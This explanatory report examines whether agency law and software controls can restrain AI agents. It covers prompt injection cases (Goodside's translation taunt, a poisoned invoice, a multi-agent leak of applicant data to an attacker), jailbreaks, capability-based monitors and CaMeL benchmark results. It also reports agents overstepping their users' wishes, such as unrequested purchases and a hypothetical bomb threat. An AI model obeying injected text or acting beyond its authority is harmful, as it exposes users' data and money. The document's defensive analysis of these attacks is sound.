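# Can law and software design keep AI agents from doing what nobody wants?

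## How AI agents act and what could restrain them

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions in other systems to carry out a person's instructions. An agent planning a trip can book the flight, charge the card and put the dates in the calendar, while a chatbot can draft an itinerary but leaves the booking to the user. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, and OpenAI released its Operator agent in January 2025. People now use agents to write and run code, sort email, answer customers and shop.

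AI agents also do things that nobody asked for, and two older practices might help stop them. Software engineers control which requests one program will accept from another, and courts apply agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Scholars disagree about how far either can restrain an AI agent, and much of the disagreement depends on how a model's text becomes an action.

### From text to action

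A language model takes in text and produces text. Alone it cannot look up today's weather or order anything. It becomes an agent when developers surround it with software that turns some of its output into requests to other programs, usually through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requesting data or an action from another program. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that agents are already under control in large part because they depend on other companies' interfaces.

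The developer begins by describing each tool that the model may use. Here is a simplified description of a weather query, modeled on an example in OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers:

```
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Look up the present weather in one city",
  "parameters": {
    "city":  "text, required",
    "units": "celsius or fahrenheit, required"
  }
}
```

The application sends this description to the model together with the user's question. If the user asks about the weather in Paris, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in "Paris" and "celsius". The application, not the model, then runs the code that fetches the temperature from the weather service. It sends the result back to the model along with everything that came before. The model then writes either an answer or another tool call, which the application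 handles in the same way.

Longer tasks work the same way. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from April 2026, describes an agent that files receipts from a business trip by transcribing each photo, extracting the amount and submitting the expense. If the company's system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly cap, the warning becomes new text in the loop, and the agent may stop to ask whether it should open the company's expense policy.

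Other software executes every call, so a developer can add a check between the request and the action. The application can discard a call or hold it until a person approves. Anthropic lets users mark each action as always allowed, blocked or in need of approval, so a user can let an agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. OpenAI also advises developers to take some choices away from the model. If the application already knows which order a customer means, ordinary code should supply the order number and the refund tool should have no field for it, so that the model cannot choose the wrong order.

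Unlike a weather query, an order makes a lasting change outside the program, which computer scientists call a side effect. Desai and Riedl give the example of a user, Marla, who has her agent buy a phonograph for $399. The tool call includes a product number, a shipping address, card details and her credentials. The retailer's API calls the bank's API, the bank adds a debt to Marla's account, and a package leaves a warehouse. The model may receive only a confirmation number. The call that places an order also looks much like the one that checks the weather. OpenAI's format has fields for a tool's name, purpose and arguments, but none for whether anyone can reverse what the tool does.

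The retailer and the bank run checks before they act. Authentication means checking who is making a request, for example by a password or an API key (a unique identifier that a service issues to an account holder). Authorization means checking whether that person may do what they ask, as when the bank compares the price with Marla's credit limit. An agent often uses its user's own credentials, so these checks verify the user's account but reveal little about what the user wants. The bank can confirm that the card is Marla's and that $399 is under her limit, but it can't tell whether she wanted this phonograph.

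Some agents need no purpose-built interface. A computer-use agent operates a screen, mouse, keyboard or command line as a person would, so it can in principle do anything the person at that keyboard could do, although websites still require logins and payment.

The loop also lets outsiders give the agent instructions. The developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of every page the agent opens all reach the model as text. Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker plants instructions in a page, email or file, and the agent obeys them as if its user had written them. The name dates from September 2022. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) reported an experiment in which Riley Goodside asked an early OpenAI model to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an order to ignore the translation and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt. That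 model could only produce text, but an agent can also carry out injected instructions. Anthropic gives the example of an email containing an instruction to forward the last ten messages to an attacker, which an agent reads while sorting an inbox.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will fully fix prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by its technical director for platforms research, David C, compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for data. Engineers stopped that attack with queries that keep data and commands apart, so the database never runs data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including, for example, a hidden line in a CV telling it to approve the candidate. Training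 and filtering make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C wants designers to assume that a successful attacker gains whatever access the agent's tools provide. Authentication helps little, because the request comes from the right account with genuine credentials.

### What the law expects of a human agent

Agency law involves three parties: the principal, for whom the agent acts; the agent; and the third party with whom the agent deals, such as a seller. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the American rules, the relationship begins when the principal and the agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. An agent who discloses who the principal is and stays within the authority given can bind the principal to a contract without becoming a party to it.

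Authority is therefore the central idea, and Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain it with an example. A principal tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail, spend no more than $100 and make sure it arrives by 10 a.m. UPS charges $95 and the Postal Service $75. Because the principal named no carrier, the agent has implied authority to choose UPS, the more expensive option, if that is a reasonable way to get the job done. Implied authority and the stated instructions together make up the agent's actual authority. If the agent hires a $150 courier instead, it has exceeded the limit and may have to pay the extra $50.

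In their 2026 article, the same two scholars change the facts. The principal calls the errand urgent, mentions no price and picks up the phone, and the agent spends $150 on FedEx. The agent was probably authorized to spend that. A payment system that receives only the carrier's name and the $150 charge cannot tell the two cases apart, because they differ in what the principal said beforehand.

Apparent authority protects the third party and places the risk on the principal, who created the impression that the agent had authority. If a company gives someone the title of vice president of operations, a business card and a purchase order, a seller may reasonably believe that this person can sign a large contract. The company must then honor the contract even if it had privately forbidden the deal.

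Agents also owe a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the principal's interests ahead of their own. If an agent is sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and finds them for $9,000, the agent may not bill the full $10,000 and keep the difference, even though the principal would get exactly what the instructions called for. The duty exists because no principal can list every temptation in advance.

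All of this depends on penalties. Human agents know that if they overstep, they can lose pay or their job, owe damages and, in bad cases, face prosecution. An AI agent has no savings or career to lose, and Desai and Riedl describe software as "not cognizant of penalties". Developers train models with numerical scores, including low ones for bad answers, but they use the scores to adjust the model's parameters, and Desai and Riedl caution against reading them as pain. A court judgment will change an AI agent's behavior only if it leads a person or company to retrain the model, cut its permissions or switch it off.

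Software cannot consent to a relationship, so an AI agent is a tool rather than an agent in the legal sense, and somebody behind it must be liable for what it does. Air Canada tried to avoid this liability after its chatbot told a customer about a discount that the airline then refused to give. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024.

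### Blocking an act, or making someone pay for it

A restraint can therefore work either before the act, by making it impossible or less likely, or after it, by assigning liability. Grimmelmann (2005) made this distinction in *Regulation by Software*, long before anyone built agents on language models. Law mostly imposes sanctions after the conduct, whereas software "simply prevents the forbidden behavior from occurring". Lawrence Lessig, on whose work Grimmelmann built, had compared software to architecture. For example, a speed bump slows a car immediately, while a speeding fine comes later.

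Credit limits, logins and approval prompts restrain an agent before it acts. They work well for rules that a programmer can state exactly, such as a $100 cap, but badly for standards such as "choose a reasonable carrier". Grimmelmann also warned that software fails more suddenly than other regulators, because an attacker can use it for new purposes and no official reviews each decision as it happens. Training a model to refuse harmful requests also works in advance, and it can handle vaguer standards than a spending cap can. But training only makes some outputs less probable, so it doesn't block an action outright as a declined card does.

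Damages, fines and chargebacks (the reversal of a card payment after the cardholder disputes it) apply after the harm is done. Unlike a spending cap, a judge can consider what was reasonable in the circumstances. But someone must first notice the harm and then find a party able to pay for it. These remedies can also help prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to add checks before the next one.

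Riedl and Desai distinguish four problems with AI agents, which call for different kinds of restraint. In the *errant tool* problem, the agent exceeds its user's wishes. For example, a *Washington Post* columnist's agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including fees, without asking first. The payment went through because the card was valid and the funds were available, but a notice from the card company gave the columnist the chance to dispute it. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain imagined a stranger case, in which an agent hears a student complain about a boring class and phones in a bomb threat.

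In the *bad tool* problem, the user wants to cause harm, for instance by using an agent to run a disinformation campaign faster and at a larger scale. Approval prompts are useless because the user will approve the agent's actions. The restraint has to come from the model's training, the services that receive the agent's requests, or laws that apply to the user.

Divided *loyalty* is harder to detect. Suppose a user wants an item for less than $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and at $450. It buys at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The company can arrange this through the system prompt, a block of hidden instructions that it adds to the user's request. The purchase is within budget, so no spending limit stops it. The user never learns of the cheaper offer, so they have no reason to complain.

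*Non-disclosure* of whom an agent represents harms the third party. Riedl and Desai point to bots that book restaurant tables for resale. If nobody turns up, the restaurant has an empty table and no customer to charge. Agency law makes human agents personally liable on a contract when they conceal the principal, which encourages them to say whom they represent. The threat of liability doesn't deter an AI agent, so the duty to disclose would have to fall on its developer or user, or be built into the interface.

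### What "unlikely" amounts to

Riedl and Desai think it "increasingly unlikely" that an agent with a harmless goal will carry out a plan that openly harms anyone. This is plausible for a single action, but agents take so many actions that even a low rate of harm may produce a substantial number of harmful ones.

Assume, purely for illustration, one failure in every 10,000 actions. A million actions then yield about 100 failures. A user whose agent takes 20 actions a day gets through 7,300 in a year, and if failures are independent the chance of at least one is

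1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^7,300 ≈ 0.52,

or about 52%. Bringing that yearly chance down to 1% would take a failure rate of roughly one in 726,000. Independence is a generous assumption for prompt injection, where one planted message can catch many agents on the same day.

Most failures would be trivial, such as a bad search or a misread date. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. If failures were spread evenly across all actions, fewer than one in 100 would be irreversible on average. But a million users, each with 20 agent actions a day, would still see about 5,800 irreversible failures a year.

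Even that figure may be low for agents that handle money and correspondence, because nearly half of the calls in the sample were for software engineering, where a programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file. The classifications came from Anthropic's own model, Claude, and the researchers could not always tell a real action from a simulated one. They noted that a single error can have significant consequences, even if such errors are rare.

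A count of an AI agent's failures doesn't show which ones can be undone. If an agent makes a hundred mistaken purchases at $5 each, the shops can refund the $500. Emailing a patient's records to the wrong address counts as only one failure, but no refund gets the records back, and only a check before the email went out would have kept them private.

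## The view that existing interfaces and payment systems already restrain agents

Shops, banks and phone companies were checking requests before acting on them long before AI agents existed. Desai and Riedl (2025) argued in a draft article, *Responsible AI Agents*, that these checks and the training that models receive leave agents little room to misbehave. Desai teaches business law and Riedl computing, both at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They wrote that the interfaces between programs make rogue actions unlikely, and may restrain software better than legal rules restrain human agents. The *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* published the article in 2026 as *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. In its more cautious abstract, they say that software engineering addresses "several" of the concerns about agents, in ways "arguably stronger than" the law's discipline of a human agent.

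They were replying mainly to Jonathan Zittrain, who wants new public rules for agents and wrote in 2024 that an agent's power to place orders "should give us pause". Besides the bomb threat, he had imagined an agent ordering a thousand pizzas.

### From separate programs to safe agents

Desai and Riedl don't number their premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. An AI agent is software, and computers keep programs separate from one another.
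2. An agent can therefore change another system only through an interface to that system.
3. Whoever owns the interface decides who may use it and on what terms.
4. Owners lose money or reputation by carrying out bad requests, so they refuse them.
5. Rogue acts that need an owner's cooperation are therefore unlikely.

Software engineers routinely keep programs separate. Even on one laptop, an email program cannot access the calendar's memory. When someone accepts an invitation, the email program adds the event by sending a title, date and duration in the format the calendar accepts. If a field is missing, the calendar returns an error.

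An agent also needs an interface, but how much this restrains it depends on what counts as one. Desai and Riedl include the command line, which they describe as "effectively an API to the operating system". By that definition, even an agent with full control of a computer needs an interface, but the user owns that interface, sets its terms and has already let the agent in. The argument is interesting only where someone else owns the interface, such as a shop, a bank or a phone company. This report calls such companies gatekeepers, because an agent needs their cooperation to complete an action.

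Gatekeepers can set terms for agents. A user may tell an agent to buy two pints of blueberries from a particular store for no more than $4 a pint, but the agent can't do it unless the store sells to it. Many services issue API keys only to people who have verified an email address or a credit card. The social network X limits how often a program may call its API. Amazon has won a preliminary court order against Perplexity, whose agent was shopping on its site. But a company can refuse only the requests it recognizes as bad, so how well gatekeepers can enforce their terms is an empirical question.

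The conclusion depends most on the premise about incentives, which is also empirical. Desai and Riedl say that wild purchases are in no one's interest. If an agent company's customers keep returning goods and disputing charges, shops and banks can stop accepting its agent's requests, and the company faces what they call "ecommerce ex-communication". They base this on reasoning about what companies would want, and give no figures on how often shops or banks turn agents away.

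The reasoning is convincing for a sale that will never be paid for, but much less so for a small one. Take a shop that earns $100 on a $400 sale if the customer keeps the goods, and loses $50 if they come back (the numbers are invented). If a share *q* of unwanted purchases comes back, the shop makes on average

100(1 − *q*) − 50*q* = 100 − 150*q* dollars

on each one. It profits from its customers' mistakes until two-thirds of them return the goods. A card company that threatens to cut the shop off would lower that threshold, but somebody has to dispute the charges first.

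### What long-distance trade shows

Desai and Riedl's best evidence that gatekeepers can manage this comes from the history of trade. Merchants have traded with distant strangers for centuries, even though an exporter who ships first may never be paid and an importer who pays first may never receive the goods. One solution is the letter of credit, in which the importer's bank promises to pay once the exporter presents documents showing that the goods have shipped. Desai and Riedl count at least nine steps between the contract and the final payment, often involving several banks and shipping companies, and something can go wrong at each step. The International Chamber of Commerce has had standard terms for these letters since 1933, and world trade reached $25 trillion in 2022.

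They explain this with the work of the economist Douglass North. Large markets force people to deal with strangers, which makes each deal more expensive to secure. Standards, reliable courts and organizations that pool knowledge add their own costs, but specialization lowers production costs enough to make up for them.

Online shops solved similar problems with newer tools. A card company tells the shop whether the buyer can pay. Marketplaces add their own protections. In 2009, one of the two authors ordered two DVDs from an outside seller on Amazon. They never came, and he worried that a crook had his card number until an Amazon representative told him that the company never gives it to sellers. Amazon also guarantees some purchases up to $2,500 and warns shoppers about products that customers often return. Ratings spread word of a seller's reputation, as gossip does in a small town. In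 the second quarter of 2024, Americans bought about $288 billion of goods online, or 16.1% of retail sales.

This history is good evidence that institutions can make trade between strangers safe enough to thrive. But most of these institutions guard against a buyer who won't pay or a seller who won't deliver. When an AI agent orders the wrong thing, the buyer still pays and the seller still delivers what was ordered, so good credit and good ratings don't prevent the mistake. Similarly, a bank handling a letter of credit checks the exporter's papers but not whether the importer's clerk ordered the right goods. Returns and chargebacks help, but only after the sale.

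The institutions also developed slowly, often in response to losses, so their history gives more reason to expect that commerce will adapt to agents than to think it already has. Desai and Riedl themselves ask what would happen if a natural disaster led many people to tell their agents to buy as much hand sanitizer as possible. A limit on requests might keep a shop's website from crashing, but each order would still look proper.

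### A phonograph for $399 and a book for $24 million

In the article's phonograph story, Marla asks Orion, an agent run by a web search company, for the best phonograph under $500. Orion searches the web, then queries several shops' product databases and receives lists of models, sellers, ratings and prices. It shows Marla a few promising models, recommends one and asks whether to go ahead. Orion sends her card details only after she agrees to a $399 model from a shop called Yangtze.

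Marla can add safeguards. If she has asked her bank to report any transaction above $250, she gets an email about this one. Her card company can also alert her whenever someone uses the card number without the physical card. After either alert, she can ask the card company to stop the payment, and if she misses both, she can still dispute the charge later.

Neither the shop nor the bank has a way to know what Marla wanted, so preventing a mistaken sale depends on Orion asking for her approval. Desai and Riedl's story includes that step because they assume that Orion is "appropriately designed and trained". Neither the shop's interface nor the bank's requires an agent to ask, and the agent that bought the $31 eggs did so without asking.

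In their other shopping case, nobody asks Marla anything. Marla, now an absent-minded historian, tells an agent named Dromedary to acquire any references to an obscure theory of evolutionary biology, but sets no maximum price. Dromedary finds a rare book at Yangtze, where a price war between Yangtze's pricing software and another seller's has raised the price of the cheapest copy to $24 million. (Two sellers' algorithms drove the price of a book about flies that high on Amazon in 2011.) Dromedary orders the book. Yangtze's API passes the charge to Marla's card company, which declines it because it exceeds her credit limit. Yangtze reports the failure to Dromedary, which tells Marla that it tried to buy a book and could not.

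The story shows a strength of the present system, because the card company stopped an absurd purchase without knowing that an AI agent was attempting it and without needing a rule about agents. But Desai and Riedl go too far when they conclude that existing mechanisms are robust even when an agent exceeds its authority. An agent's authority depends on what the customer asked for, while a bank sets a credit limit by estimating what the customer can repay, so an agent can exceed its authority and still stay well under the limit.

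Suppose the book costs $400 and Marla would have paid at most $60. With the same agent, equally vague instructions, and the same checks by the same companies, the purchase now goes through. Let *w* be the most Marla would willingly pay and *L* her remaining credit. The card company declines any price above *L*, but it approves every price between *w* and *L*, even though Marla doesn't want to pay that much. If *L* is $10,000, the company declines the $24 million book but approves the $400 one.

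A credit limit therefore caps how much Marla can lose but does little to make a loss less likely. The cap is valuable because it prevents a shopping error from costing her $24 million. But 25 foolish purchases at $400 each would use up her whole $10,000 limit without any being refused. In the 2025 draft, Desai and Riedl remarked that the phonograph story seemed to leave open the possibility of purchases within Marla's credit limit that she didn't want. They cut that sentence before publication, though they still grant in the published article that "smaller mistakes can happen".

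Marla could narrow the gap by setting a cap of her own. Desai and Riedl suggest coding an upper limit on eBay spending into the agent's software, and they think this might hold an agent to its instructions more firmly than anything a principal can do with a human. That is plausible for the cap itself, but Marla has to think of a number first, and the trouble with the book began because she hadn't thought of one.

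### The bomb threat and the training of models

This view is easier to defend for shopping, where a bank can refuse the payment, than for Zittrain's example of a student who complains of a boring class and whose agent phones in a bomb threat. Desai and Riedl answer that the agent would have to come up with the plan, find a service that places phone calls, and get that service to accept the request.

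Commercial phone services such as Twilio require an account. Someone who opens one usually provides an email address and a payment card, which the police can use to trace them. These companies also don't want to become known for carrying bomb threats. In the draft, Desai and Riedl added that a phone service could analyze the audio that programs send it and reject some of it.

They also admit that an agent company might want its agents to call restaurants and hotels that don't take bookings online. The company would then already have an account, so authentication would succeed before the student typed anything. The trail would deter a person who was planning a threat, but it would not stop an agent that had misread a complaint. The remaining safeguards are the phone company's screening, if it does any, and the chance that the model never proposes a threat.

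For that last safeguard, Desai and Riedl rely on value alignment, which means training a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. They call it a strong and under-recognized barrier to rogue agents. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text from books and the web. A model trained only this way imitates its sources, so it may produce abuse or instructions for a bomb. Developers next train it on sample requests paired with good answers, as Riedl and Desai explain in their 2025 paper. In the last stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers with numbers, and a second program learns to predict their ratings. Developers use its predictions to score many more answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring ones more probable. Another language model can replace the human raters.

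Companies that train models to behave well mostly aim to make them helpful, honest and harmless. Desai and Riedl concede that these words are ill-defined and can conflict, as when a model helps one person in a way that harms another. Still, a popular commercial model will probably refuse a direct request to plan a bomb threat. A user who wanted such a plan would have to jailbreak the model (write a prompt designed to override its training) or find a model without such training. This is an empirical claim about particular models, and whether it holds can change with each release and each new jailbreak.

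Riedl and Desai describe interfaces as a "secondary firewall" for the cases where alignment fails. Put as a formula, the chance of a harmful act is

P(the model attempts it) × P(the gatekeepers accept it, once the model attempts it).

If a model attempted a bomb threat in one conversation out of 10,000, and phone services let through one such call in 100, a threat would get through in one conversation out of a million. These figures are made up, but they show why two imperfect barriers can work well together.

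Alignment and gatekeeping both work best on acts that look bad, and they tend to fail together on acts that look ordinary, such as buying the $400 book. Buying a book is harmless and looks helpful, so the model's training gives it no reason to refuse, and the shop is glad to sell. If the agent chose badly in one order out of 100 and shops accepted 99% of its orders, the chance of a bad purchase going through would still be about one in 100.

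A prompt injection attack can also look ordinary. Riedl and Desai consider what training does about accidents and malicious users, but an attack that plants instructions in an email involves neither. The user means no harm, and the agent doesn't misinterpret the user's request. The agent follows the wrong person's instructions, and its training rewards following instructions.

### Whether software is easier to restrain than people

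Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, reports an apparent consensus that software cannot be an agent under the common law, although he also suggests that agency might be a matter of degree, with a stronger case for applying the doctrine to more autonomous systems. Desai and Riedl use agency law only as a list of problems to solve, and then ask whether software solves them better. Their comparison includes these points:

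| | Human agent | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What creates the relationship | Both sides consent | Someone builds the software, and often someone else deploys it |
| Exact instructions for work in the real world | Not plausible | Not plausible |
| A requirement to keep the principal informed | Possible, with great room to disobey | Possible, with little room to disobey |
| Penalties for exceeding authority | Lost pay, damages, sometimes prosecution | None that the software would feel |
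| A requirement that third parties know the limits of the agent's authority | Depends on the agent's honesty and fear of liability | Engineers can build it into the system |

Software has an advantage over an employee when a programmer can write a duty into code. If a developer programs the application to send a receipt after every purchase, the model doesn't control whether it is sent, while an employee can forget to report a purchase or lie about it.

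But most of the gatekeepers in the article's examples would stop a human just as well. If Marla gave her card to a human assistant who tried to buy the $24 million book, the card company would decline that charge too. The assistant would also have a job to lose, and would probably have called her on seeing the price. Credit limits and logins are good reasons to think some rogue acts will fail, but not that software is safer than a person who faces the same limits.

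Software is easier to restrain than a person when its developer gives it only a few narrow tools. An agent whose only tools look up orders and issue refunds of up to $50 can do nothing else, while a clerk with the same duties can also take something from the stockroom. This advantage shrinks as the tools become more general, and little of it would remain for a computer-use agent as skilled as a person. Desai and Riedl also note that agents might make more mistakes than people do, and costlier ones, because they work so fast. Neither version of the article compares error rates for human and AI agents, so the draft's "perhaps more so" and the published abstract's "arguably stronger" are conjectures.

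### What Desai and Riedl concede

They worry about vague instructions more than the book story suggests. They accept that nobody can specify everything an agent should do in the real world, so they propose that the agent explain how it understands a task before doing anything irreversible. They think asking for approval at every step would frustrate users who bought an agent to save time.

In the case of the urgent package sent by FedEx for $150, the agent could explain to the surprised user that it chose FedEx because the package was urgent and there was no price limit. If it explains this before paying, the user can still add a limit. Desai and Riedl warn that a model's explanation may not match the process that produced its choice. The explanation is still useful, since a user can correct a wrong plan without knowing where it came from. But agent companies would have to build this feature,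 so it would be an addition to the restraints that already exist. The same is true of the duties of loyalty and disclosure that Desai and Riedl want developers to train into models.

The published version also discusses OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer and had two million weekly users by early 2026. It can type any command that its user could. In the bomb-threat example, part of the protection was that the agent might not know of a suitable phone service or how to use it. Desai and Riedl accept that an agent with a command line gets around such barriers, and they rely instead on authentication. Authentication still protects accounts the agent can't access, but many people are already logged in to their email and shopping accounts on the computer where the agent runs.

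In their 2025 draft, Desai and Riedl argued that computing costs would prevent swarms of forgotten agents from lurking online, but the published article omits this barrier. They put the largest models at over a trillion parameters. Larger models need more arithmetic for each word they produce, so keeping one running day and night would be expensive. But the draft also describes simple programs that sleep until a timer or a news alert wakes them, such as a trading bot that checks the market every 30 seconds. A cheap program like that could call the expensive model only when something happened, so the cost of using the model would hardly limit how long an agent could stay online.

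Desai and Riedl concede that determined wrongdoers can jailbreak a model or run one without alignment training. But they argue that anyone with some programming ability could already do most of what people fear from agents, and that online services have long defended themselves against spam, botnets and other automated attacks. The draft also called a flood of malicious users unlikely, but they dropped that sentence in 2026. Their remaining claim, that the problem is familiar, is probably right, but a familiar problem can still outgrow the defenses against it. A phone service that can handle a hundred fraudsters with programming skills may not be able to handle ten thousand once agents make those skills unnecessary.

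## The view that agents need permission systems built for them

Ordinary interfaces check the user's account but not the user's task, so many security engineers want a separate permission system for agents. It would compare each request with the task and keep working even after an attacker has fooled the model. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) argues that choosing an action and authorizing it are separate decisions, which most agents merge. The model picks a tool call, and the user's standing login is enough to carry it out. Suresh and Gao would treat every call the model proposes as an untrusted request that other software must approve.

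The gap is widest on the user's own computer, where no shop or bank can block what the agent does. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to organize a project's experimental results and write a summary. The operating system has permissions for reading files, using the network and starting other programs, but none for summarizing results. The agent often gets all three permissions, and an attacker who takes it over can combine them to send confidential files to an outside server without doing anything the system forbids.

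### Ideas from the time-sharing era

Engineers worked on similar problems in the 1970s, when many customers shared one large computer. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out principles that agent security still relies on. *Least privilege* means that a program gets only the permissions its present task needs. *Complete mediation* means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", as summarized in the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*. *Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it.

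Engineers call the component that does this checking a reference monitor. It works only if no request can bypass it and the programs it checks can't alter it. For an AI agent, a reference monitor would be ordinary software between the model and its tools. A prompt instruction never to pay strangers doesn't qualify, because an attacker can get the model to ignore it.

A monitor that checks every request can still allow harm if it considers only who is making the request. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it a license to write files there. Users could also name a file where the compiler should put debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's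 billing file, which happened to be in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a license for that directory, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had some authority from the user and some from Tymshare, but no way to indicate which it was using. Adding a check for the billing file wouldn't have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and would later hold more. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications turned out to need more than two.

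He came to prefer capabilities. In computer security, a capability is what Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls "an unforgeable ticket", which proves that whoever presents it may use a particular object. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a ticket for the output file. A user with no right to change the billing file has no ticket for it, so the trick fails, and nobody has to maintain a list of forbidden names.

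An AI agent that reads email is a confused deputy too, since it acts with its user's login while reading text from strangers. Capabilities would also help when one agent delegates to another, because the first agent can pass on a weaker version of its own capability. An agent with a ticket for five payments within the hour could give a helper a ticket for one payment in the next ten minutes, but not a ticket for six payments.

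### What a monitor can enforce

Some rules are beyond any monitor that works by watching a program and stopping it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which ones. (A policy, in this literature, is a rule about what a program may do.) As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarize the result, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which say that some bad thing never happens. Let σ be one run of the program, meaning the whole sequence of its actions. A policy is a safety property if, whenever σ breaks it,

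some finite opening part τ of σ exists such that every run beginning with τ also breaks it.

A run that breaks such a rule goes wrong at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can repair it. "Pay out no more than $100 in total" has this form. If an agent pays $60 and $30 and then tries to pay $20, the monitor can stop the third payment because it has kept a running total. "Send nothing outside the company after reading a patient's file" also has this form, although the monitor has to keep a record of what the agent has read.

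A monitor that can only stop an agent's actions cannot enforce the rule "Close every incident ticket you open." The agent might always close an open ticket later, so there is never a point at which the monitor should step in. A monitor that can also add actions can do more, for example by closing the ticket itself. Some secrecy rules are unenforceable for a different reason. Checking whether an outsider could infer a secret from an agent's behavior requires comparing runs in which the secret differs, and a monitor has access to only one run.

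One way around the first limit is to inspect the agent's plan before the agent starts. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes software that converts a plan written as code into a map of the paths the plan could take. If any path ends with a ticket still open, the software rejects the plan, describes the faulty path to the model and asks for a new plan. Because the software simplifies loops, it also rejects some safe plans.

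Schneider's result concerns rules that someone has already written down. "Never buy anything Marla wouldn't want" is a safety property, since one unwanted purchase permanently violates it. But a monitor can enforce it only if Marla's wishes are available in a form that software can check, and she had never stated her wishes about the $400 book.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is the best-known attempt to build these ideas into an agent. It appeared in 2025 and extends a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which two language models divide the work. One model plans without reading any untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL handles a request as follows:

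1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program, in a restricted version of the Python language, that contains every tool call the task might need.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When a line calls for reading something messy, such as finding an address in an email, the interpreter passes the text to the second model, which returns only the address.
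3. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. The tags carry over to anything computed from that value. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, give the example of a recipient's address taken from an untrusted email, which remains marked as untrusted.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the policies that apply. Each is a small function that looks at the call and the tags, then allows or denies it.

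CaMeL's designers call the tags capabilities, but the tags describe data, whereas Hardy's tickets grant permissions.

Here is an invented example. A bookkeeper tells an assistant to pay this month's invoice from Harlow Paper, and the planning model writes:

```
text    = read_file("harlow_invoice.pdf")
details = quarantined_model("Find the account number and amount", text)
send_money(recipient=details.account, amount=details.amount)
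```

The invoice is for $1,200, but an attacker has added two sentences to it in white type. One is an instruction to the assistant to email the company's bank statements to an outside address. The other is a false notice that Harlow has changed banks, with the attacker's account number.

The order to send the statements fails even without a policy, because the planning model finished the program before the interpreter opened the invoice, the program has no email step, and the model that reads the invoice can't send anything.

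The false account number gets further, because the program runs exactly as planned but with the attacker's number in `details.account`. A policy has to stop the payment, and Nikolaou and colleagues give one that forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. The interpreter finds that the account number came from the invoice and refuses the call.

An honest invoice would fail the same test, because its account number comes from the same kind of file. To pay any invoices, the company has to give the agent a trusted source for account numbers, such as its own list of suppliers. It also has to decide what to do about the amount, since an attacker could change $1,200 to $12,000. It might let the agent pay up to the sum on the purchase order and ask the bookkeeper about anything more. The company has to make these decisions itself before CaMeL can reliably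 enforce them.

### How CaMeL performs

The newest detailed measurements come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, which Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues published in October 2026. They started from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, banking, Slack and travel tools, along with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals. They divided the tools among specialist agents and added an orchestrator agent that takes the user's request and delegates parts of it. They tested each of five models on 949 attacked tasks under each setup.

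Splitting the work among several agents exposed a weakness. In one trial, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. CaMeL protected each agent individually. The database agent and the orchestrator followed their plans, but the orchestrator pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so it planned an extra step and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

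The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a separate set of data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that contains material from a tool. The results, in percent, were:

| Model | Attacks succeeding, no defense | With CaMeL | With multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defense | With CaMeL | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
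| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
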